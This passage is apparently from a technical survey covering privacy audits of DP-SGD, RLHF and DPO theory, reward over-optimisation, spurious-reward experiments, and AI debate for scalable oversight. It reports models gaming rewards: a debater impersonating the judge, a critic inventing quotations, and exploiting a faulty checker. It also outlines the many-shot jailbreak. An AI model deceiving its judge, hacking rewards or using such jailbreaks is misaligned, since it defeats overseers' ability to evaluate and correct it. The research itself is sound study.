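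The cause was an error in scaling the noise, which has to match the most that one example can change the batch's gradient. The code averaged the loss over a batch of 4,096 examples, which divided each example's gradient by 4,096. Because this happened before clipping, one example could still change the result by the full clipping limit. But the code scaled the noise as if one example could change the result by only 1/4,096 of that limit, so it added 1/4,096 of the noise needed. The developers accepted the finding and began adding the missing noise, which made the model much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two other programs with very similar mistakes.

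Other errors occur in calculating the guarantee. Desfontaines found one in the documentation for a release of smart-meter data from the energy company OhmConnect. The analysts had used a random 12.4% sample, which strengthens privacy, and had multiplied an ε of 6.8 by 0.124 to get 0.843. The correct formula, ln(1 + 0.124 × (e^6.8 − 1)), gives 4.72. Like the rounding errors in robustness certificates, these mistakes made the stated guarantees false even though the underlying theorems were correct.

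### What an audit can establish

A proof gives an upper bound on ε, and an audit gives a lower bound. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, the proof, the program or the audit must contain a mistake. Otherwise, the attack used in the audit has not refuted the claimed upper bound, but a stronger attack might.

Audits can also be wrong. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) examined audits that chose the attack's threshold and measured its success on the same models, which favours thresholds that did well by luck. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this by discarding the models they had used to choose their threshold. When the 2026 paper reproduced one published audit and corrected the problem, the lower limit on ε fell by 74% for a model with a proved ε of 1, and by 12% for one with a proved ε of 10.

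Training a large language model thousands of times for an audit is impractical. A method that takes less compute includes some of a set of test examples in a single training run, and the auditor guesses which ones were included. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) studies the limits of this approach, which seems unable to reach the true ε for some algorithms. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) instead proposes a "privacy debugger" that programmers would use to inspect the software's internals during development.

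### Why weak guarantees seem to protect people

Most audits yield values far below the proved ε. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) call guarantees with ε of 7 or more "essentially vacuous" in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, yet models with such values often resist the best known attacks. NIST reports that none of the deployed differentially private systems it considered had suffered a successful privacy attack, while attackers had repeatedly broken systems that only removed identifiers.

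One explanation is that the proofs are too pessimistic. The usual analysis of DP-SGD assumes that the attacker sees the model after every training step, but developers normally release only the final version. In *The Last Iterate Advantage*, Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024) estimated the privacy loss for the final model alone by treating the model as linear. None of the existing attacks they tried revealed more privacy loss than the estimate, but the estimate is unproven, and they constructed artificial cases in which it was too low.

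Lowy and colleagues weakened the attacker in a different way, by assuming it knows only that the training data are a random half of a known pool, rather than knowing every record but one. For some pools, a private selection method with ε = 7.5 limits this attacker to a success rate of 52.5%, whereas the ordinary guarantee at the same ε allows 99.9%.

The other explanation is that the attacks are too weak. Aerni and colleagues showed that the usual tests miss the worst leaks because they average over everyone in the data. In one test on CIFAR-10, with false positives held to 0.1%, an attack identified 4% of the training images overall but succeeded 99.9% of the time on the most exposed image. The most exposed images tend to be mislabelled or unusual, such as a ship on land. When Aerni and colleagues targeted examples of this kind and adapted their attacks to five defences that had no privacy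 proofs, they found roughly ten times as much leakage as earlier tests had.

They then ran DP-SGD with so little noise that its guarantee was meaningless. Under the same stronger attacks, it leaked less than all five defences at similar accuracy. So clipping and a little noise seem to give protection beyond what is proven, and weak attacks can't fully explain the low leakage. But only experiments support this protection, as with adversarial training. *Stolen Memories* (2019) tested its own attack on privately trained models and warned that the benefits of a large ε "cannot be taken for granted".

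Desfontaines argues in *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?* that a large ε is still better than no limit, partly because a developer who learns of a successful attack can lower ε until the proof becomes meaningful. This is a good reason to prefer DP-SGD to an unproved defence, but it helps only with future releases, because nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded.

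### Why a proof was possible

Differential privacy has an exact specification. It compares the probabilities of a procedure's outputs with and without one record, so nobody has to decide which facts are sensitive or what counts as harm.

The training procedure also enforces differential privacy whatever the network learns. Clipping limits each example's influence even if its gradient is enormous, and the noise is large enough to mask an influence of that size. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the loss, the size of the network or the reasons it generalises, so the open questions about deep learning don't affect it. The guarantee also covers anything people later do with the model, as long as they don't use the private data again. Randomised smoothing has a similar advantage, since its certificate holds for any classifier.

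A proof that doesn't depend on what the network has learned can't establish whether the network's answers are good. VaultGemma's guarantee would hold even if every factual statement the model produced were false. Guaranteeing true answers would require an exact definition of truth for any question a user might ask, and a training step that enforced that definition as reliably as clipping limits the size of a gradient.

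## Training language models on human feedback

Nobody has an exact definition of a good answer, so developers train language models on people's judgements. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses some older mathematics, but it spread because it worked in experiments. Theorists later derived what the training would produce under ideal conditions, and other researchers measured how real training differs.

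### The three steps

In *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) call RLHF the dominant way to align language models. They divide it into three steps:

1. Train the model to imitate answers that people wrote. The result is the reference model, π_ref.
2. Show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. Train a second network, the reward model, to give the better answer a higher score.
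3. Use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

The second step relies on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. If answers a and b have rewards r(a) and r(b), a person prefers a with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A reward difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

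The third step looks for the model π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers y that the new model produces. It is zero if the two models are identical. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers include the penalty because the reward model was trained on answers like the reference model's, so its scores for very different text are unreliable.

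In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The training took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, and nobody had to define a backflip. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which is about 135 times as large. Both results were experimental, and no theorem showed that a model trained this way would behave well on new requests.

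### What ideal training would produce

For any one prompt, a formula gives the model that maximises the objective:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 0.5. The exponentials are about 7.39 and 1, so the better answer gets 7.39/8.39, or 88%, and the other gets 12%. The average reward is 0.88 and the KL divergence is 0.33, so the objective is 0.72. Always giving the better answer would raise the average reward to 1, but it would also raise the KL divergence to 0.69 and lower the objective to 0.65.

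The proof starts by writing the objective as β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*), where only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best choice is π = π*. Control theorists had derived similar formulas well before RLHF.

The formula describes the best possible result, which standard training does not reach. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) estimated the highest reward available at each level of KL divergence for two models, one that writes summaries and one that answers harmful prompts. PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, fell well short of that limit at every level tested. Best-of-N, a much simpler method that generates N answers and returns the one with the highest reward, came close to it. But at high KL divergence, this took almost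 10,000 answers per prompt, which is too much computation for ordinary use.

### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) used the formula to derive a training method, known as DPO, that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. The first step is to solve the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. The term β ln Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Putting the model in training, π, in place of π* gives a loss for each pair, where w is the preferred answer and l the rejected one:

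loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β ln(π(l)/π_ref(l)))

In the earlier example, the probabilities of 88% and 12% give 0.28 and −0.72 for the two terms inside the brackets. Their difference is 1, the same as the difference in rewards. Ordinary gradient descent can lower this loss using a fixed set of comparisons. In the paper's experiments, DPO did about as well as PPO-based methods or better, with almost no tuning. The theory behind DPO came before its use, although RLHF itself began as practice.

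DPO and RLHF lead to the same result if people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the comparisons cover all possible answers, and training reaches the optimum. Real comparisons cover only a tiny fraction of possible answers, so DPO can lower its loss while making the preferred answer less likely. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer 40% of the time, the rejected one 40% and some third answer 20%. If training changes these to 20%, 1% and 79%, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.20 with β = 0.5, although the preferred answer is now half as likely. This happens because the loss depends only on the first two answers and falls mainly as the gap between them widens.

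*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) showed that this happens in real models and can make training have the opposite of its intended effect. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could make "Yes" much more likely. Preference training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

The problem arises when the preferred and rejected answers are similar. Both depend on the same network parameters, so lowering the probability of one refusal can also lower the probability of another. A theoretical analysis of this failure produced a score that identifies such pairs, and filtering out the high-scoring pairs prevented the failure.

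### Over-optimising the reward

Even a perfect optimiser would only maximise the reward model's scores, which are an imperfect substitute for what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effects of this mismatch in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, because repeatedly asking people would have cost too much. They then trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 comparisons judged by the large one, and optimised a language model against the small ones.

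The true reward rose at first and then fell, while the small models' scores kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the true reward:

best-of-N: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b come from measurements and differ between the two methods. The best-of-N formula peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for N up to 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted the results for N up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher true rewards, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

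The KL penalty did not increase the true reward at any given KL divergence, so it acted like stopping training early. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their hyperparameters.

Their results also contradict a simple theory of reward errors. The theory assumes that the score is the true reward plus independent noise, and that the reward and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Under these assumptions, the true reward should rise by half as much as the score on average. In the experiments it fell as the score rose, so at least one assumption must be wrong.

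DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, and its developers left open whether it would over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it does. The researchers used GPT-4's judgements in place of true reward. Gao and colleagues' formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fitted the results well.

Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved in a simplified setting that the gain in true reward is at most

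s × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, s the spread of true rewards and p the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. If p is 0.01, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the most useful K from about 5.3 to 9.9, and the limit on the gain by only 37%.

A curve of this form closely fitted the results of experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter model stood in for human raters. The fit is surprising because the proof assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of every other's, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models are useful because they generalise to new answers. The bound also levels off as K grows, so it does not explain why the true reward falls.

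### When the KL penalty fails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail to help if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. In that case, some models can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference model.

For example, suppose a model behaves like the reference model 99% of the time, and the other 1% of the time it gives an answer that the reference model would give once in a million tries. The KL divergence is only about 0.08. If the reference model would give that answer only once in a trillion tries, the KL divergence rises only to 0.22. The table shows how much the average reward could rise from errors alone, for normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 and for heavy-tailed errors that exceed any large number t with probability 1/t².

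| How rare the answer is | KL divergence | Gain with normal errors | Gain with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.08 | 0.05 | 10 |
| One in a trillion | 0.22 | 0.07 | 10,000 |

The KL penalty grows slowly as answers get rarer, but heavy-tailed reward errors grow quickly, so for any fixed penalty weight β, the gain from a rare enough answer outweighs the penalty. This breaks the assumption that a model close to the reference in KL divergence cannot exploit the reward's errors very much.

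Kwa and colleagues measured existing reward models and found that their errors looked light-tailed. The theorem therefore describes a way training could fail, but nobody has shown that it explains any particular failure. Kwa and colleagues also proved that, with light-tailed errors, weakening the penalty can make the ideal model as useful as desired. But light tails alone don't guarantee this. If the error were always minus twice the true value, the reward would be the true value with its sign reversed, and training would favour the worst answers.

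### Random rewards that improved mathematics scores

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A popular algorithm, GRPO, generates several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The obvious explanation for why models improve with this training is that they learn from the rewards which reasoning is correct.

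In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with several kinds of reward. Correct rewards raised its score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 29.1 percentage points, from 49.4%. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong solution raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. An improvement in this model's score therefore did not show that it had learned from the content of the rewards.

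Models from other families, OLMo and Llama, mostly gained little or got worse when trained with random or wrong rewards. Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference between families to some models' tendency to write Python code while solving problems, even though they couldn't run it.

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Change when told to start with Python |
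|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 points |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 points |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | −21.6 points |

With random rewards, the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers that used code eventually rose to 95.6%. Across the different rewards, more than half of the model's average gain came from questions where it switched from words to code. Training apparently brought out a skill the model already had.

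Shao and colleagues suggested that random rewards favour code because of clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that typically limits how far one round of updates can raise a token's probability to 20% above its old value. A token with a probability of 50% can rise only to 60%, but one at 90% has a limit of 108%, so clipping doesn't restrict its rise. Clipping therefore holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones, so random rewards could strengthen the model's existing tendencies.

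Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disputed this. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the same model often improved with clipping turned off. They also calculated that clipping's effect was at least 17 times smaller than the rest of the update. This calculation is weaker evidence than the experiment because the rest of the update is random and mostly cancels out over many steps, while a small, consistent effect adds up. Shao and colleagues had also seen some runs improve without clipping, but attributed this to chance.

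Another explanation is that Qwen had memorised the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model completed any problem exactly. When they trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic, it improved steadily with correct rewards but not reliably with random ones.

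Memorisation probably explains much of the original result, but not all gains from random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports gains on newly generated problems. Mao, Yu and colleagues compared two versions of one OLMo model, from just before and just after developers began training it on more specialised data. Both versions learned from the same written answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. The gains therefore depended on what the model could already do, as well as on the rewards.

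Some of Mao and colleagues' most striking figures come from the best of many runs. In one set of 16, the best run improved from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was 4.5 points. Picking the best run also requires knowing the right answers, and random rewards were supposed to exclude that information.

Part of the original gain may not have been an improvement in reasoning. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that several popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, reported starting scores well below those in official or standardised tests. Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen base model initially scored lower because it was tested in a chat format it had not been trained on, and that much of the apparent gain came from adapting to the format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) instead attributes the gains to particular layers that retrieve memorised answers. But it classifies questions as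 leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, so it assumes much of what it sets out to explain.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and found that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. In one study, a Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. But when another study used a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% using a correct checker. Random errors mostly slow learning, but a model can learn to exploit consistent errors. A rising reward is therefore poor evidence that a model is learning what its developer intended.

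### Theorems about the limits of alignment

Several theorems describe more generally what alignment training can achieve. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that the reward gained by an ideally trained model is exactly β times the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between the trained and original models. In the two-answer example, this is 0.5 × (0.33 + 0.43), or 0.38, which matches the rise in average reward from 0.50 to 0.88. The formula needs no assumption about how rewards are distributed, but it applies only at the optimum, which PPO and DPO failed to reach.

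Monteiro Paes and colleagues also proved that errors in the reward can have an exponential effect. If the reward model in the example scores the worse answer at 2 instead of 0, the ideal model gives that answer 88% of the time. A stronger penalty, β = 2, lowers this to 62%. Averaging several reward models removes their independent errors but leaves any errors they share. These results help to explain the decline that Gao and colleagues had measured four years earlier, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no new experiments on it. Their theorems also assume a correct "true" reward, and defining one is a large part of the alignment problem.

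Sahoo and colleagues argue more broadly that no version of RLHF can represent diverse human values, resist manipulation and remain practical to compute, because the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of features that describe a situation. With 50 yes-or-no features, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations. This is a worst-case argument, and a real model may not need to learn every combination separately. Their definition of representing values also compares only averages, so a system could meet it while serving a minority badly. They use the result to explain known problems, such as models that flatter their users, and do not report a new failure that it predicted.

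In 2023 Yotam Wolf and colleagues proved, under certain assumptions, that if training makes a behaviour rare without removing it, a long enough prompt can still bring it out. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, and assume that the two can be distinguished by the text they produce. Each sentence of a suitable prompt then gives the badly behaved part more weight in the model's continuation. Suppose that part starts with a weight of 0.1% and each sentence triples its odds. After seven sentences its weight is 69%, and after ten it is 98%. Training that cuts the starting weight a thousandfold adds only about six sentences to the prompt an attacker needs.

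Nobody knows how well the theorem's assumptions match a real model. Language models normally give every possible text some probability, so bad behaviour is rarely impossible. But it is much harder to check that a model contains two parts that prompts can separate in this way. The theorem also covers only the model itself, so a separate filter could still block a harmful prompt or answer.

Wolf's result came closest to predicting a failure. Users were already getting around models' safety training with carefully written prompts when the theorem was published, but it implied that longer prompts should work better. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic filled long prompts with up to 256 invented dialogues in which an assistant answered harmful questions. Several leading models then answered such questions themselves, and the attack succeeded more often as the number of dialogues grew. The theorem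 could not be used to predict how many dialogues a given model would withstand, because nobody can measure the starting weight or how much each dialogue changes the odds.

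## Debate as a way to supervise stronger AI

Training on human feedback depends on people being able to tell which answer is better. If a system writes a program too large for anyone to review, people may reward an answer that only looks right. Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight. Debate is one proposed solution. A second AI system looks for flaws in the first one's answer, and a weaker judge decides which is right. Unlike RLHF, debate started as a theoretical argument, years before anyone trained language models to debate.

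### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the following game:

1. Two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, see a question and each give an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the debate and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
4. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and training reinforces whatever wins.

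The proposal relies on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point. With 10 possible statements at each of 20 turns, there would be 10²⁰ possible debates, but the judge would read only one. If both debaters choose their best statements, that debate is evidence about all the others.

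### What the theorem says

Irving and colleagues made this argument precise using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need. They replaced the human judge with a program that must run quickly, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

If only Alice speaks, she can convince this judge of any answer that has a short, checkable proof. Questions with such proofs form the class NP. Sudoku is an example, since a solution is much easier to check than to find. If Bob can reply, Alice needs a statement that survives every possible reply. Irving and colleagues showed that when the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, two perfect players can lead the judge to the right answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it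 takes. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most researchers believe it is much larger.

A debate can shrink a large question to a small one. Suppose Alice says there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16, when there are six. She must say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob challenges a half she miscounted.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's split | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
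| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 + 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 | 15 |

Because Alice's total is false, she must give a false count for one of the halves at every split, until she has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge only checks four additions and whether 15 is prime. For a range of about a million numbers, 20 splits would be enough.

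Bob can play this way only if he knows the true count in each half. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which makes this possible.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a network that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it identified 59.4% of digits correctly. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the judge sided with the honest one for 88.9% of images if the liar had to name a digit in advance, and for 74.4% without that rule.

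### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people, many of them about physics problems. Dishonest debaters exploited several loopholes, which the researchers closed with new rules. For example, some debaters used a vague term and decided later what it had meant. To prevent this, the researchers added cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate that doesn't know how the debate has gone since.

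Researchers studying debate found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a mistake that neither side could find, even though both knew the conclusion was wrong. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, the honest debater can only say that any given step has a 0.1% chance of being the bad one. The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because a dishonest opponent can make the same complaint about a long argument that is correct.

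Prime numbers are again a simple example. A quick test can show that a number with hundreds of digits is not prime without revealing its factors. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above it. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he would need information about the factors to know which one, and RSA encryption relies on nobody being able to find the factors of such numbers.

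Bob could find the factors if he had unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, a judge can trust only arguments that the debaters have enough computing power to check. The class of problems that debate can settle then shrinks from PSPACE to MA, which is similar to NP except that the checker may use random numbers and occasionally make a mistake. The 2018 theorem is still correct, but it assumes unlimited computing power, so it doesn't apply to any debater that anyone could build.

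### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. In its simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. If the reasoning has T steps, an honest debater does work roughly proportional to T × log T and wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of questions people must answer doesn't grow with T.

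Human judgements vary, so the paper also covers a judge who gives each answer with some probability. Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore assumes that if every probability changes by at most some amount, the chance of reaching a given conclusion changes by less than K times that amount. The number of human judgements needed then grows with K² but still not with T.

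However, the number of judgements can be very large even though it doesn't grow. The published protocol samples 192d² × log 100 judgements of the disputed step, with d = 150K, which is about 20 million for K = 1. The researchers checked a version of this theorem with somewhat different constants in the proof assistant Lean.

The main drawback is that Alice has to write out an argument that people could check in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system's own reasoning may be short while the version people can follow is too long to produce. For instance, a programmer may quickly see that a design will work but need hundreds of pages to prove it to someone who doesn't program. Obfuscated arguments can't win under this protocol, but it covers far fewer questions than the original theorem seemed to cover.

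### Betting on the steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting a question into smaller ones, but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives a probability for each. Alice then chooses one subclaim to pursue and bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low.

Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the conclusion to hold. One is false, but neither she nor her opponent, Bob, knows which. In an ordinary debate, Bob would have to guess the false one and would usually lose. In a debate that allows probabilities and bets, he can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice bets that 90% is too low for one of them, she gains 0.1 if it is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. She is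 choosing blindly, so she picks a true subclaim nine times out of ten and her average gain is zero.

The paper proves two guarantees about Alice's average payoff, where d is the number of levels of subclaims and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors:

honest Alice, against any Bob: at least 1/ρ^(d+1)

any Alice, against a suitable Bob: at most (share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η

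Here η is a small number that Bob can reduce by using more computing power. The first guarantee requires that Alice can answer all her own subclaims and that her argument is stable. An argument is stable if ρ, the largest factor by which errors can grow between the subclaims and the conclusion, is small. For example, suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. Overturning 100 of the 400 at random would remove the majority. Each favourable study would have only a 25% chance of being overturned, but the conclusion would be certain to change, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 100 steps that must all be right, a 1% chance of error in each can have the same effect, so ρ is 100.

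Alice can't win with a true answer if all her arguments for it are unstable, because the protocol can't distinguish them from obfuscated arguments and rejects them. The second guarantee holds without stability, so unstable arguments make the protocol less useful but don't help a dishonest Alice. Stability also affects how much training is needed, because the difference in payoff between honest and dishonest play shrinks as ρ^d grows. With five levels, training would need roughly 1,000 debates to get a useful signal if ρ is 4, and 100,000 if ρ is 10.

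The amount of computation Bob needs also limits the result. It grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing him needs the true answers, so nobody could run it. The guarantees also hold only on average over questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one.

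The first published proof contained an error, as Adam's did. The original definition of stability didn't support the main theorem, and a July 2026 version corrects the error. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) explores a different approach, in which a single AI system has to convince the judge without an opponent.

### Experiments with and without hidden information

Many early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked, as in the digit game. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Weaker language models acting as judges answered 76% correctly after a debate and 48% without one. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding problems that the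 judge could see in full, and found weaker and more mixed benefits.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage also shrinks when the judge can read the story. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from finding the right passage, which is easier than helping a judge follow reasoning beyond its ability.

The paper's own experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which one model defends its answer and nobody criticises it. The judge saw both the problem and the proposed answer. The table shows how much debate improved the judge's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

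| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (could be chance) |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two failures, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. A single critique also worked as well as a longer exchange, so these gains don't depend on the many rounds that make debate powerful in theory.

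Results with human judges are mostly encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 became 6.9 points more accurate after a debate, but 1.3 points less accurate after consultancy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Results for AI judges varied. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

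### Training models to debate

These experiments mostly used debaters that were not trained to win, whereas the theory is about debaters that are. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested such training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. One copy of the model, Alice, wrote solutions, and another, Bob, criticised them. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of "yes" votes and Bob's was the rest. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

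Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held up. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% when the correct answers determined the reward. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

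The result depended on a word limit, which isn't part of the theory. In early runs without one, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long text. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also leave less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think fooling the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters.

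Bob didn't become honest either. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but late in training he rarely did, and he behaved as he did when told to attack. With a deliberately weakened judge, he invented quotations and bluffed. Alice's solutions still improved, so debate can improve answers even if the critic is dishonest, but Bob's behaviour is not what Irving and colleagues hoped for.

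Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy for the model. Neither experiment tested questions without a checkable answer, where debate is most needed.

### From an equilibrium to a trained model

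The theorems about honesty describe an equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. For prover–estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in every approximate equilibrium of a game where Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds to it, Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is a small number from the theorem's conditions. They don't prove that training a neural network reaches such an equilibrium.

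Training can miss an equilibrium even in a very simple game. Suppose Alice chooses a number x and wants xy to be small, while Bob chooses y and wants it to be large. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both follow their gradients with a learning rate of 0.1, each step gives

new x = x − 0.1y

new y = y + 0.1x

Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, the players circle the equilibrium and move about 0.5% farther away at each step. After 500 steps they are 12 times as far from it as at the start. Other update rules solve this game, but no theorem guarantees that they work for large networks.

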